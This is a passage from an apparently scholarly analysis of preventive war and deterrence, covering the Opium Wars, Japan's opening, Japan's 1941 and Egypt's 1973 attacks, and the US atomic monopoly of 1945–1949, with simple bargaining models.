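The two sides also disagreed about what the Qing had promised. The English text of the treaty let British subjects live in the "cities and towns" of the five ports, while the Chinese text suggested that merchants would stay by the harbours and only consuls would live inside the walls. Local people at Guangzhou were hostile to the foreigners, and officials kept the foreigners outside the walls. In 1847, after a British raid on the river forts, the governor-general promised to open the city in two years, but his successor refused in 1849. No court or third power could settle the quarrel, and each government could honestly accuse the other of bad faith.

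War resumed in October 1856, after Chinese officers arrested the crew of the *Arrow*, a Chinese-owned vessel with an expired Hong Kong registration. The governor-general eventually returned the sailors but did not apologise, and the British attacked Guangzhou. France joined the war after a Chinese magistrate had a French missionary executed. The Qing were already fighting the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that lasted from 1850 to 1864, and could spare few troops for the coast.

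The Qing had one success, in June 1859, when British and French envoys tried to force their way past the Dagu forts on the river route to Beijing. Qing gunners sank several gunboats and inflicted more than 400 casualties. They had improved the forts, and the attackers had to cross mud under fire. Denial worked at this one strong point, but it did not deter the two powers. They returned in 1860 with about 18,000 men, landed further up the coast, took the forts from behind and marched on Beijing, where they burned the emperor's Summer Palace.

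Peace through Qing submission had lasted 14 years. The Qing could defeat one attack, but they could not prevent the next or harm Britain itself. If they refused a new demand, they therefore risked another expedition, while Britain risked comparatively little by making the demand.

### Japan watches the war next door

Perry arrived in July 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers, and a letter from the American president. He said he would return for an answer, and in February 1854 he came back with a larger squadron. On 31 March the shogun's representatives signed the Convention of Kanagawa.

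In 1825, Japan's shogunate ordered coastal authorities to drive foreign ships away. Lilienfeld (2022) argues that Japan's seclusion had been mostly nominal for two centuries and became real only in the early nineteenth century. In 1842, as news of China's defeat arrived and before any fleet had come to demand concessions, the shogunate replaced the order with instructions to give foreign ships food and fuel and then send them away.

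In *Lessons from the War Next Door* (2010), the historian John Dower argues that the shogun and his officials yielded quickly to Perry because of their "acute grasp of their military vulnerability". They used the same Chinese and Dutch reports as the scholars who were warning about Japan's weak coastal defences. One such scholar, Mineta Fūkō, published a five-volume account of the Opium War in 1849. The shogunate tried to suppress it, apparently because its description of corrupt Qing officials could easily be read as a criticism of the government in Edo.

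The information reaching Japan was often poor. Mineta's Chinese sources mixed facts with half-truths, and his illustrators imagined the battles. In 1854, the Japanese authorities questioned a man back from China who believed that Britain was arming the Taiping rebels. Others told them that Britain was helping the Qing, as *Chinese and Japanese Studies of Early Sino-Japanese Contacts* relates. But officials could still see that a much larger country had lost badly to a small foreign force. Generals in Edo also had no need to hide the defeat from the shogun to protect themselves, because it was China's defeat and not theirs.

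Japan also had less to give up, as the main agreements show:

| Agreement | What the weaker side conceded | How the stronger side got it |
|---|---|---|
| China and Britain, 1842 | Hong Kong, 21 million dollars, trade at five ports | Three years of war |
| Japan and the United States, 1854 | Supplies at two ports, help for shipwrecked sailors, a consul | A display of warships |
| Japan and the United States, 1858 | Trade at Kanagawa and four other cities, limits on tariffs, extraterritoriality | Negotiation, during China's second war |
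| China, Britain and France, 1858–1860 | About ten more ports, travel inland, ministers in Beijing, Kowloon, 16 million taels of silver | Four years of intermittent war |

Perry dropped his request for a trade agreement in 1854. *A New Interpretation of the Bakufu's Refusal to Open the Ryukyus* explains that the shogunate (*bakufu* in Japanese) also refused to open the Ryukyu Islands, south-west of Japan, and came to see the importance of claiming control over them. Perry made a separate agreement with the Ryukyu kingdom that summer. He was flexible about what he wanted, and the shogunate did not consider anything he obtained worth a war.

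We therefore cannot tell from the events of 1854 whether Japan avoided war because it knew more than China or because it had to concede less. The treaty of 1858 is a better test because it required much larger concessions, and the shogunate again signed without fighting. The American consul, Townsend Harris, had warned its officials that British and French fleets would come from China to impose harsher terms, and news of the Qing surrender at Tianjin reached Japan just before the signing. This suggests that China's defeats influenced the shogunate even when the demands were large, though Harris was still not asking for territory or an indemnity.

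Few in Japan expected the foreigners to be satisfied. Nagayama Nuki, another author who wrote about the Opium War, feared that "their violent blaze has not burnt out." The shogunate made concessions anyway, without a believable assurance that the foreigners would demand no more. One likely reason is that its leaders expected to use the time to strengthen their defences. Abe Masahiro, its chief senior councillor, had batteries built in Edo Bay and ended an old ban on large ships. A government that hopes to catch up has a reason to accept bad terms if they leave it free to arm.

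### Satsuma and Chōshū

The shogun did not control all of Japan's forces. Powerful lords governed their own domains, and many samurai wanted the emperor in Kyoto to lead resistance to the treaties. Two domains in the south-west, Satsuma and Chōshū, fought Western navies.

In 1862, samurai from the Satsuma domain killed a British merchant, Charles Richardson, who had failed to make way for their lord's father on the road. Britain demanded £25,000 from Satsuma and the execution of the killers. Satsuma refused, and in August 1863 seven British ships went to its capital, Kagoshima. After the British seized three of Satsuma's steamers, the domain's batteries opened fire in a storm. The British burned much of the town but lost 13 men, including the flagship's captain, and left without the money. Satsuma later paid with a loan from the shogunate but never handed over the killers.

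In 1863 the emperor ordered the foreigners expelled. The shogunate had no intention of enforcing the order, but the domain of Chōshū acted on it and fired on American, French and Dutch ships in the Shimonoseki Strait. In September 1864, 17 ships from four nations destroyed Chōshū's batteries, and landing parties carried off the guns. Chōshū agreed to keep the strait open, and the shogunate accepted an indemnity of three million dollars.

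Both Satsuma and Chōshū knew of Western power. Satsuma had been casting Western-style cannon for years. Itō Hirobumi and Inoue Kaoru, two young Chōshū men studying in London, hurried home in 1864 to tell their leaders that resistance was hopeless, but could not persuade them to stop.

Domestic politics better explains the domains' defiance. A domain that defied the foreigners gained standing with the imperial court and embarrassed the shogun, who would have to deal with the consequences. Fearon's basic model leaves out such motives, as well as the honour of a lord whose retainers had killed a man for him. Defeat changed both domains' policy, and within a few years they were buying Western ships and rifles, often from British merchants.

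### How Japan caught up

The shogunate opened a naval school at Nagasaki in 1855 with Dutch instructors. In 1860, a Japanese crew sailed the steam warship *Kanrin Maru* to San Francisco with some help from American sailors. Chōshū bought about 7,000 rifles in 1865 and used its new army to defeat the shogun's forces the next year. In 1868, Satsuma, Chōshū and their allies overthrew the shogunate, arguing that it had failed to repel the barbarians. They kept the treaties they had denounced, abolished the domains, and introduced conscription and a national land tax.

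Western governments let Japan build a modern navy. They mostly wanted trade and safe harbours, and the navy did not yet threaten them, so they had no motive for preventive war. The peace Japan had kept by submitting lasted long enough for it to renegotiate the terms. Japan defeated China in 1895, and by 1899 new treaties had ended extraterritoriality in Japan.

Historians disagree about why China did not do the same and how much of its earlier weakness was technological. In *Weapons of the China Wars*, Garrett (1998) considers the difference in weapons essential to explaining how small European forces won, though not the only factor. He rejects the idea that Chinese soldiers were inferior, since many fought to the death. The Hoover Institution puts more weight on inexperience and poor strategy, and argues that the Qing should have drawn the British inland, beyond the reach of their ships.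 But this would have left the ports and the Grand Canal exposed, and British losses were small at Sanyuanli, the Institution's main example.

Vries (2017), in *The Age of Gunpowder*, reviews a book by the historian Tonio Andrade, who dates the military gap from the mid-1700s. Andrade attributes it to European science, especially ballistics, and to a long period in which no serious enemy forced the Qing to innovate. Vries objects that the Qing fought wars that went badly in Burma, Vietnam and Nepal, and reformed nothing afterwards. He emphasises that the Qing state collected far less revenue, as a share of the economy, than Western states or Japan. It spent only a fraction of what Britain did on its forces and kept supporting hundreds of thousands of nearly useless hereditary troops.

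These accounts partly answer different questions. Weapons and ships largely explain the battles of 1841, but they explain much less about China's defeat by Japan in 1895, because China had bought modern warships by then. Vries attributes that defeat to poor fighting and the lack of a unified command, and he considers China's underlying problem institutional.

The effect of internal revolt is harder to judge. UnHerd (2020) puts the deaths in the Taiping Rebellion at 20 million, compared with 20,000 in the First Opium War, and says the Chinese government barely noticed the latter. That claim is exaggerated, since the emperor sent tens of thousands of extra soldiers to the coast and punished senior officials over the war. But the rebels, unlike the British, threatened to replace the dynasty. The revolt consumed money and troops that the Qing needed against the foreigners, yet it also led provincial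 leaders to raise new armies and buy Western guns. Those armies saved the dynasty and its old system of finance and command, whereas in Japan the rebels won.

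## Japan in 1941 and Egypt in 1973: attacks by the weaker side

Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, and Egypt attacked Israel in October 1973. Both governments knew that their enemy was stronger, whereas China entered the First Opium War partly because it did not know how strong Britain was. Neither Japan nor Egypt expected to win a fight to the finish.

*Asymmetric Conflicts* (Paul, 1994) studies wars in which weaker states attacked stronger ones, including these two. Deterrence theorists usually assume that a credible threat of retaliation prevents such attacks. Paul assumes that leaders weigh gains against losses, but thinks that their decision depends on timing and how they see the situation. He argues that a weaker state is more likely to attack if it has a plan for a short war with limited aims, an offensive advantage that will soon disappear, a great-power ally, and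 rulers who are under pressure to fight. Because he studies wars that happened, his cases help explain why deterrence failed but cannot be used to estimate how often it fails.

With limited aims, the weaker side does not have to win the whole war. In the example of the disputed province, suppose the stronger side holds 0.8 of it. The stronger side would win a full-scale war with probability 0.9 but suffer losses equal to 0.25 of the province's value, so war is worth 0.65 to it. If the weaker side seizes 0.1 by surprise, the stronger side still has 0.7, and if only a full-scale war could recover the lost land, it does better to accept the loss. If the weaker side seizes 0.2, the stronger side has only 0.6 left and does better to fight. The weaker side therefore has to judge how large a loss the stronger side will accept.

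### Japan's oil and America's shipyards

According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), the United States had about ten times Japan's industrial capacity, and Japan could not invade it. In the Pacific, however, Japan briefly had more aircraft carriers (10 to 3) and battleships (10 to 8).

Japan was about to lose this lead. Its whole navy had about 70 per cent of the American navy's tonnage in late 1941, but Congress had voted in 1940 for a huge expansion. The Japanese expected, based on both countries' building programmes, that the figure would fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. The balance in the air changed even faster. Japan built 3,200 combat aircraft in 1941 and the United States built 1,400. In 1944, Japan built 8,300 and the United States built 37,500.

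Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and wanted an East Asian empire that could supply its raw materials. The United States wanted Japan to leave China and had been restricting sales of steel, scrap iron and aviation fuel. In July 1941, Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, a French possession within reach of the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. President Roosevelt responded by freezing Japanese assets in the United States.

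Roosevelt wanted to keep some oil flowing to Japan because he thought a complete cut-off would drive it to seize the Dutch oilfields. But officials who favoured a harder line, including Dean Acheson at the State Department, refused every permit Japan needed to buy oil. This cut Japan off from the source of about 80 per cent of its oil. Roosevelt found out in August and left the ban in place, for reasons that remain unclear.

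Japan's oil reserves would last 18 to 24 months at normal rates of use. Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough for a year and a half of war, and he doubted that it could win a sweeping victory in that time. According to Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*, he advised reaching an agreement with the United States.

The falling oil reserves led the armed forces to press for a deadline. *The Decision for War*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, describes the series of deadlines that followed. On 6 September, a conference before the emperor gave the prime minister, Konoe Fumimaro, about six weeks to reach a settlement. Later that month, Nagano and the army chief of staff, Sugiyama Hajime, demanded a decision by 15 October. They cited the oil shortage, American reinforcements in the Philippines and the season, since December and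 January had the best tides and moonlight for landings. Konoe resigned, and the war minister, General Tōjō Hideki, replaced him on 18 October. A conference on 5 November gave the diplomats until 25 November, a deadline later extended to the 29th. The navy feared that by March 1942 American naval strength might make its plan impossible.

### What Japan's leaders said about the odds

Nobody at these conferences proposed to conquer the United States. In a paper for the 6 September meeting, the armed forces called it "well-nigh impossible to expect the surrender of the United States" and hoped instead that American opinion would change after Japanese victories in Southeast Asia or a British surrender to Germany. Nagano thought the Americans would probably plan for a long war from the outset. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who conceived the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned Konoe in 1940 that he could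 "run wild" for six months or a year but had no confidence about the years after that.

The leaders were even more pessimistic about waiting. Suzuki Teiichi, the head of the planning board, said on 6 September that liquid fuel would run out by June or July 1942 even under strict rationing. In November, Tōjō estimated that it would last two years, but he also feared that Japan would become a third-class nation "if we just sat tight". On 29 November, Konoe asked why Japan could not go on "with broken economic relations but without war". Tōjō replied that this would mean "gradual impoverishment". The leaders of the weaker side were using the reasoning of preventive war. Going to war at once offered a small chance of a tolerable peace, and they expected that chance to shrink every month.

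Japan could instead have regained American trade by withdrawing from China and Indochina, but its leaders feared that the United States would then demand Manchuria too. The September paper predicted that a better-armed United States would answer any concession with more demands. The embargo made American restraint harder to trust, because it showed how badly the United States could hurt Japan whenever it chose.

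In late November, American officials drafted a three-month truce. Japan would leave southern Indochina, and the United States would sell it cotton, medical supplies and some oil for civilian use. American military leaders liked the idea because it would give them time to reinforce the Philippines, but that delay would have reduced Japan's remaining advantage. Roosevelt dropped the draft on 26 November, after China protested and his secretary of state advised him that Japan was unlikely to accept.

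In explaining why Japan went to war, Record gives pride as much weight as oil. Nagano declared in September that Japan would rather go down fighting than "ignobly surrender without a struggle". Serving officers held six of the eight main seats at the meetings that prepared these decisions, and seven after Tōjō became prime minister. The army considered war with the United States the navy's business and never seriously assessed American strength. It was content to go ahead unless the navy said outright that the war was hopeless.

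The oil embargo does not fully explain the decision either. On 2 July, before the embargo began, another conference had approved the move into southern Indochina and accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States. The embargo then limited how long Japan could delay its decision.

### How Japan misjudged the United States

Japan planned to seize Southeast Asia, fortify the islands around it, and inflict such heavy losses on the Americans at each island that they would agree to a settlement. Many Japanese officers thought Americans were too comfortable and too divided for a long war. They expected the United States to decide that what it had lost was not worth the fighting needed to win it back.

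But the way Japan began the war made such a settlement very unlikely. The attack on Pearl Harbor ended the isolationist opposition that had constrained Roosevelt, and Americans supported a total war. If Japan had attacked only the British and Dutch colonies, Roosevelt would have had trouble getting Congress to declare war. Some army planners had wanted to take Malaya first and bypass the Philippines to delay American entry. The navy objected that American ships and aircraft in the Philippines would then threaten Japan's supply route. The navy's plan was safer for the invasion fleets, but it gave up any chance of keeping the United States out. Japan surrendered in 1945 and lost its empire.

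The Americans had misjudged Japan too. Acheson recalled the feeling in Washington that "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack to bring anything but disaster. But Japan's leaders considered the peace on offer a disaster as well. Most of America's superiority still lay in its factories and unfinished ships, so Japan had a reason to fight in 1941 rather than face those ships in 1944. Roosevelt had kept the fleet at Pearl Harbor and sent long-range bombers to the Philippines to deter Japan. These forces could threaten a Japanese advance, but Japan could destroy many of them in a surprise attack, which gave it a reason to strike first.

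### Egypt's plan for a limited war

Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in the Six Day War of 1967 and held it as far as the Suez Canal. Egypt wanted it back, but Israel had little reason to give it up. In 1973 Henry Kissinger, the American national security adviser, told the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that it was hard to get Israel to trade land for a ceasefire it already had, "in order to avoid a war they can win". Avey (2019), in *Tempting Fate*, uses American records and participants' memoirs to reconstruct how Egypt responded.

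The CINC index can be misleading. It rates Egypt as more than twice as strong as Israel throughout this period, but by 1973 Israel's GDP per head was nearly 12 times Egypt's, and it spent almost three times as much per soldier. Israel could also mobilise an army of roughly the same size as Egypt's within three days. Egypt's planners concluded that Israel was decisively superior in tanks and aircraft, and that a battle of movement in the open desert would be disastrous.

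The Egyptians expected the military gap with Israel to widen. American military loans to Israel rose from $30 million in 1970 to $300 million a year in 1972 and 1973. Hafiz Ismail, the Egyptian national security adviser, told Kissinger that within a couple of years Israel's own arms industry would free it from American pressure. The United States and the Soviet Union were improving relations and seemed content to leave the dispute alone. In January 1972, Egyptian students demonstrated for military action. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, concluded that the Americans would not act until he broke the deadlock by force.

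In 1971, Sadat told Soviet officials that he needed only "ten centimeters of land east of Suez". Egyptian troops would cross the canal, take a strip six to ten miles deep, and dig in. Surface-to-air missiles would protect them from the Israeli air force, and Israel's tanks would have to attack prepared positions. This was a form of deterrence by denial on ground that Egypt had just seized. In October 1972, when the generals asked Sadat whether he wanted to liberate the occupied territory or to improve the chances of a political solution, he answered, "Breaking the ceasefire."

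Sadat also needed Syria to attack at the same time. He told its president, Hafez al-Assad, that Egypt would push on to the mountain passes deeper in the Sinai, but privately ordered his army to stop well short of them.

Egypt attacked on 6 October 1973. Israeli intelligence had not expected it to, partly because it believed Egypt would lose such a war. In two days, Egypt moved 90,000 soldiers and 850 tanks across the Suez Canal. It suffered 208 casualties, though its planners had feared at least 10,000. Israel's first counterattacks failed, and within days its ambassador told Kissinger that Israel had lost 400 tanks to the Egyptians.

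Sadat then turned down an early ceasefire, hoping a longer fight would force the Americans to press Israel. When Syria came close to collapse, he overruled his generals and ordered an advance towards the passes. Egypt's tanks moved beyond the cover of the missiles, and the Israelis drove them back, inflicting heavy losses. By 18 October, Israeli forces had crossed the canal in strength, and they then surrounded Egypt's Third Army.

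Egypt lost the war militarily, but Sadat got the American involvement he wanted. In January 1974, Israel agreed to withdraw to 20 kilometres east of the canal, and the peace treaty of March 1979 provided for the return of the Sinai. The treaty also depended on Sadat's 1977 visit to Jerusalem, which in effect recognised Israel, and on the United States' interest in drawing Egypt away from the Soviet Union.

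### Why Israel's nuclear weapons did not prevent the attack

Israel has never publicly acknowledged having nuclear weapons, but outsiders estimate that it had about 15 warheads by 1973. Egypt's leaders took the weapons seriously. Most Egyptians lived along the Nile, where even a few bombs would have been catastrophic. In 1966, Sadat told the American secretary of state that Egypt would have to launch a preventive war if Israel acquired the bomb, but Egypt never launched one.

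Non-nuclear states quite often fight nuclear ones. Avey counts 16 wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, and 19 between states without nuclear weapons. There are far more pairs of states without nuclear weapons, so these totals do not show which kind of pair is more likely to fight.

Avey weighs the harm a nuclear strike could do to its user's interests against the benefits. A strike can bring condemnation, draw in other states, encourage nuclear proliferation or destroy the thing in dispute. A government is more likely to accept these risks if it faces a great danger, such as an invasion of its homeland or the loss of its army. A non-nuclear state can therefore fight a nuclear one if it keeps the danger to its opponent small. Avey concludes that a weak state has more freedom to fight this way than a strong one, whose attack would be more alarming. He expects such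 wars mainly where the nuclear state is also much stronger in conventional forces.

Egypt's behaviour fits this account. One Egyptian military official recalled "some gambling that Israel would not go nuclear unless we crossed their borders". Early in the war, Sadat let Kissinger know that Egypt would not "deepen the engagements or widen the confrontation", an assurance Kissinger could pass on to Israel. The Egyptians also expected the United States and the Soviet Union to restrain Israel, and they had chemical weapons to retaliate with.

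It is harder to show that Israel's nuclear weapons changed what Egypt did. Ismail later said that the message to Kissinger was meant to protect Egypt's cities and economy, which Israel could also have bombed with conventional weapons. Avey accepts that Egypt was too weak to attempt much more than it did, and calls his conclusions tentative because he had no direct access to Egyptian documents. Egypt might well have fought much the same war if Israel had lacked nuclear weapons.

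It is also uncertain what Israel did with its nuclear weapons during the war. According to some reports, it carried out an operational check of its Jericho missiles, which had a range of about 500 kilometres. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan seems to have considered a nuclear threat or demonstration, but Prime Minister Golda Meir and other leaders ruled out nuclear strikes. Avey thinks any missile check was probably a signal to Washington to speed up deliveries of conventional arms. If so, it is weak evidence that Israel was trying to frighten Egypt or Syria.

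Syria's halt on the Golan Heights on 7 October is just as hard to interpret. Murhaf Jouejati, who spoke with Syrian officials, says it was partly meant to reassure Israel that Syrian forces would go no further. But Syria had planned only to retake the Golan, and its troops failed to secure the heights before Israel counterattacked. Israeli signals during the fighting cannot explain the original limits of Egypt's plan, because Sadat had set those limits before the war.

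### How far the stronger side would go

Japan and Egypt both relied on the stronger side to stop fighting before it used its full strength. Japan attacked American territory and seized most of Southeast Asia, then hoped that Americans would tire of the war. Egypt attacked only land that Israel had occupied six years earlier, and told the United States, Israel's main ally, that it would go no further. Israel could credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons to save itself, but much less credibly to keep a strip of desert beside the Suez Canal.

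Egypt could also expect outsiders to stop the fighting. The two superpowers feared that the conflict would spread, and they arranged a ceasefire while Egypt still had troops east of the canal. No neutral power could have done the same for Japan. Britain and the Soviet Union were already fighting Japan's ally Germany, and Japan attacked Britain and the United States at the same time.

Ordering more ships would probably not have made the United States safer from Japan in 1941, since it would have given Japan another reason to attack soon. A peace that Japan's leaders could accept might have been a better deterrent, though it would probably have meant letting them keep part of their conquests in China. In 1973, Israel's nuclear weapons did little to protect the Sinai, so Israel depended on Egypt's fear of losing a conventional war. But Sadat was willing to lose one if it brought the United States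 into diplomacy between Egypt and Israel.

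## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945, and no other state had such a weapon until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. In the meantime the two governments fell out over Germany and over Eastern Europe, where Soviet troops were helping communists take power. Japan had attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders expected to lose a brief naval advantage, but the United States did not use its own temporary advantage to attack the Soviet Union, and it did not stop the Soviet bomb programme.

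### A small stockpile

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 6 American bombs in 1945, 11 in 1946, 32 in 1947, 110 in 1948, 235 in 1949 and 369 in 1950. Other counts are lower. The military history site Weapons and Warfare gives 13 for 1947 and about 50 for late 1948, and one estimate for June 1950 is just under 300. The counts may differ partly because some include bombs that lacked essential parts. In the spring of 1947, the stockpile probably consisted of parts for seven bombs, none of which was fully assembled.

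Ordinary bombers had to be modified to carry atomic bombs. According to Weapons and Warfare, the air force had 60 modified bombers towards the end of 1948. They would have needed five or six days to prepare, leave their base in New Mexico, collect the bombs elsewhere and fly to a forward base. By June 1950 the air force had more than 260 suitable aircraft.

Very few Americans knew these numbers. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, complained in 1949 that the public could not tell whether the country had five bombs or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). The government did not release yearly totals for this period until 1993 (Federation of American Scientists, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*). Soviet spies had worked inside the British and American atomic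 programmes, so Stalin may have known more about the stockpile than most senators.

The Soviet Union was much stronger on land. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home, and American studies concluded that Soviet forces could easily overrun large parts of Western Europe. The same studies predicted that the Soviets would avoid a major war for several years unless they misjudged the risks.

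### What an atomic attack could achieve

American planners assumed that a war with the Soviet Union would be total. The first plan, Pincher (1946), would have sent bombers from Britain, Egypt and India while the United States mobilised for an invasion. Later planners had smaller forces available and relied heavily on atomic bombs. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, argues that the planners wanted above all to win such a war by destroying Soviet industry. They welcomed the idea that the bomb might also deter war, but they did not design their plans around deterrence.

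In October 1948, the secretary of defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what the planned attack on the Soviet Union would accomplish. A committee of officers from all three services, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon, replied in May 1949. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, known as the Harmon report, covered a plan to attack 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days, mainly with atomic bombs.

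The committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths, another 4 million casualties and a loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity, with oil refining hit especially hard. But it judged that Soviet industry could recover, that the government would keep control of the population, and that the bombing alone would not make it surrender. It also expected most Soviet citizens to become more willing to fight. This judgement is plausible, because the Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the war against Germany and had still won.

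Soviet forces would also keep most of their ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. They would weaken only later, as fuel and equipment ran short.

These results were a best case, because the committee had been instructed to assume that every bomb would reach its target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were studying the chances of delivery separately. The forecast of Soviet land campaigns was also flawed, because nobody had told the intelligence officers who prepared it when, or on what scale, the Allies might use atomic weapons, so they could not allow for the effects.

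Even so, the committee wanted the air force to be ready to deliver as many bombs as possible. It considered an early atomic attack the only way to seriously damage the Soviet war effort quickly, and expected such an attack to reduce Allied losses in the rest of the war. According to the historian David Holloway, the Joint Chiefs' next emergency war plan, Offtackle, assumed that an atomic attack on 70 cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

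The monopoly therefore created only a limited capability gap. The United States could do terrible harm to Soviet cities without suffering the same in return, and its larger economy would probably have prevailed in a long war. But its European allies might have spent much of that war under Soviet occupation.

### How a shift in power can lead to war

Fearon attributed preventive war to the rising state's inability to commit to a deal. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows when that inability makes a peaceful deal impossible.

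Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and each period counts 0.9 as much as the one before. The winner of a war gets the whole prize from then on. The declining state would win with probability 0.6 today, and war would reduce its payoff by 0.1 per period, so fighting now is worth (0.6 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 5 to it.

If the declining state waits, the rising state can give it at most the whole prize this period, worth 1. Suppose that in later periods the rising state makes the offers and concedes only what the declining state could get by fighting. If the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.55, a later war is worth (0.55 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5 to it. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, slightly more than fighting now, so the rising state can concede enough to avoid war.

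If the chance falls to 0.2 instead, a later war is worth only 1, and waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The rising state cannot make a believable offer worth 5, so the declining state attacks, even though both sides know all the numbers and both lose by fighting.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning a war fell from 0.6 to 0.2 in eight steps of 0.05, the rising state could concede enough at each step to prevent a war. If the whole fall came in one period, it could not, because it could concede no more than that period's prize.

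Powell's general rule is that war follows if the value of war to the rising state grows by more than the width of the bargaining range from one period to the next. In his own version of the model, the declining state makes the offers and keeps more of the later benefits, so it can tolerate a larger shift. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, two very patient states will fight when the rising state's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 0.25.

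Powell explains two of Fearon's other commitment problems in the same way. When a state decides to negotiate rather than strike first, power shifts at once because its rival can now strike first. Concessions such as the islands Stalin wanted from Finland also shift power. A series of concessions need not cause a war if each changes the balance only slightly, but a single concession that changes it sharply, such as handing over a mountain pass, can.

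Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, argues that a state with a very large military advantage may attack to prevent a small shift in power that a less dominant state would tolerate. Fighting a weak opponent brings smaller losses, and the result is more certain, which matters to leaders who dislike risk. In the basic model, by contrast, the size of the shift that causes war does not depend on how strong the declining state is at the start.

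To test this, Schub compared 113 cases involving rivals with nuclear programmes and 16 involving major powers whose relative capabilities were changing. He measured the initial balance by military spending. The probability of preventive conflict, 16 per cent at baseline, rose by 21 percentage points when the declining state's share of the pair's capabilities increased from 0.44, as between Egypt and Iraq, to 0.98, as between the United States and Iraq. The initial balance probably also influences which states start nuclear programmes, since a very weak state might not dare to, and this would make the result less reliable.

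Schub's argument helps to explain American restraint after 1945. The Soviet Union was poorer than the United States, but it had a huge army close to America's allies. A war to stop its bomb programme would have been long and costly. (American officials faced the same choice over China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and some writers now apply similar reasoning to rival AI projects.)

### The case for attacking first

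The military advocates of preventive war believed that no defence could stop all the bombers in an atomic attack. If so, the only safe course was to destroy the enemy's bombers, or the factories that made them, before the enemy could attack. The Soviet Union would have atomic bombs within a few years, and after that the United States could not attack without risking its own cities.

General Orvil Anderson was the main author of an official 1947 report on the air war against Japan. It argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction, so destroying that force first is self-defence. Anderson later lectured on these ideas as head of the Air War College. Admiral Ralph Ofstie advocated preventive war with atomic weapons in a classified April 1948 memo. Colonel Matthew Deichelmann wrote in an air force journal that the public needed to understand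 the danger so that the country's leaders would have the power to act.

Some civilians took a similar view. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in an August 1950 speech that Americans should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace".

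A board headed by Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. In December 1947 it warned that a surprise attack could be catastrophic and that only offensive measures would generally work as a defence. It wanted the United States to reconsider what counted as aggression. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to the White House and marked the relevant paragraphs for President Truman, noting that such a change was a political decision for him to make.

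James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, added a letter explaining that the marked passages proposed a new law. It would define an "incipient attack" and make it the president's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic retaliation to prevent or hinder an atomic attack on the United States. Gentile considers this an implicit call for preventive war because the retaliation would come before the United States had been hit.

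This interpretation goes too far. Striking an enemy who is about to attack is usually called pre-emption, and a government might accept it but reject a war meant only to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Forrestal's wording mostly fits pre-emption. Anderson's definition of an act of war is much broader, because it would justify an attack years before the enemy was ready to use its new force.

Advocates of preventive war never came close to controlling policy. Bernard Brodie, an early theorist of nuclear strategy, later recalled that it had been a "live issue" for a very small but earnest minority. The air force chief of staff removed Anderson from his post after he recommended it in a 1950 interview, and the government disowned Matthews's speech.

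### Why the United States did not attack

In 1946 and 1947, the shortage of bombs was enough to explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. With parts for only seven bombs, it could not have destroyed Soviet industry. A smaller attack on the Soviet atomic programme would also have been difficult, because American intelligence knew little about where the main plants were.

By 1949 the shortage of bombs explains less about why the United States did not go to war. The Harmon committee assumed that the air force would deliver every bomb in the plan, but still did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. The American stockpile was also growing quickly, so in the short run the United States could strengthen its attack by waiting. This weakened the case for war at any particular moment, although the Soviet atomic programme was also making progress.

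The Soviet army better explains the later years. The Soviet Union could not reach American cities with atomic weapons, but it could respond to an American attack by invading Western Europe, which the United States most wanted to protect. A war that began with the loss of Western Europe would have been very damaging even if the Americans eventually won.

There were also moral and political objections to preventive war. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile cautions that Truman was writing after deterrence had become the accepted policy, and that his military planners had thought mostly about winning. Still, Truman had the authority to change the policy and did not. Many Americans believed their country should never strike first, so a president who did so would have had to defend a surprise attack that killed millions of people.

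It is hard to know how much the moral objections mattered, because the military prospects were so poor. A promise of quick victory from the Joint Chiefs would have tested those objections more severely. The treatment of Anderson and Matthews shows that the government did not want to be associated with preventive war, but it may have been concerned about its alliances as well as the morality of such a war.

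American officials also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. The Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime atomic project, had said it could take up to 20 years. But General Albert Wedemeyer, the army's director of plans, warned in January 1947 that the Soviets would have the bomb within a few years.

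Officials discovered this mistake in September 1949, when the Soviet Union had tested one device and the United States had well over a hundred bombs. If the mistake had been the main reason for restraint, one would expect them to have seriously considered attacking then. Instead, the Truman administration decided to develop the hydrogen bomb and review its strategy. The wrong estimate may still have made the debate less urgent.

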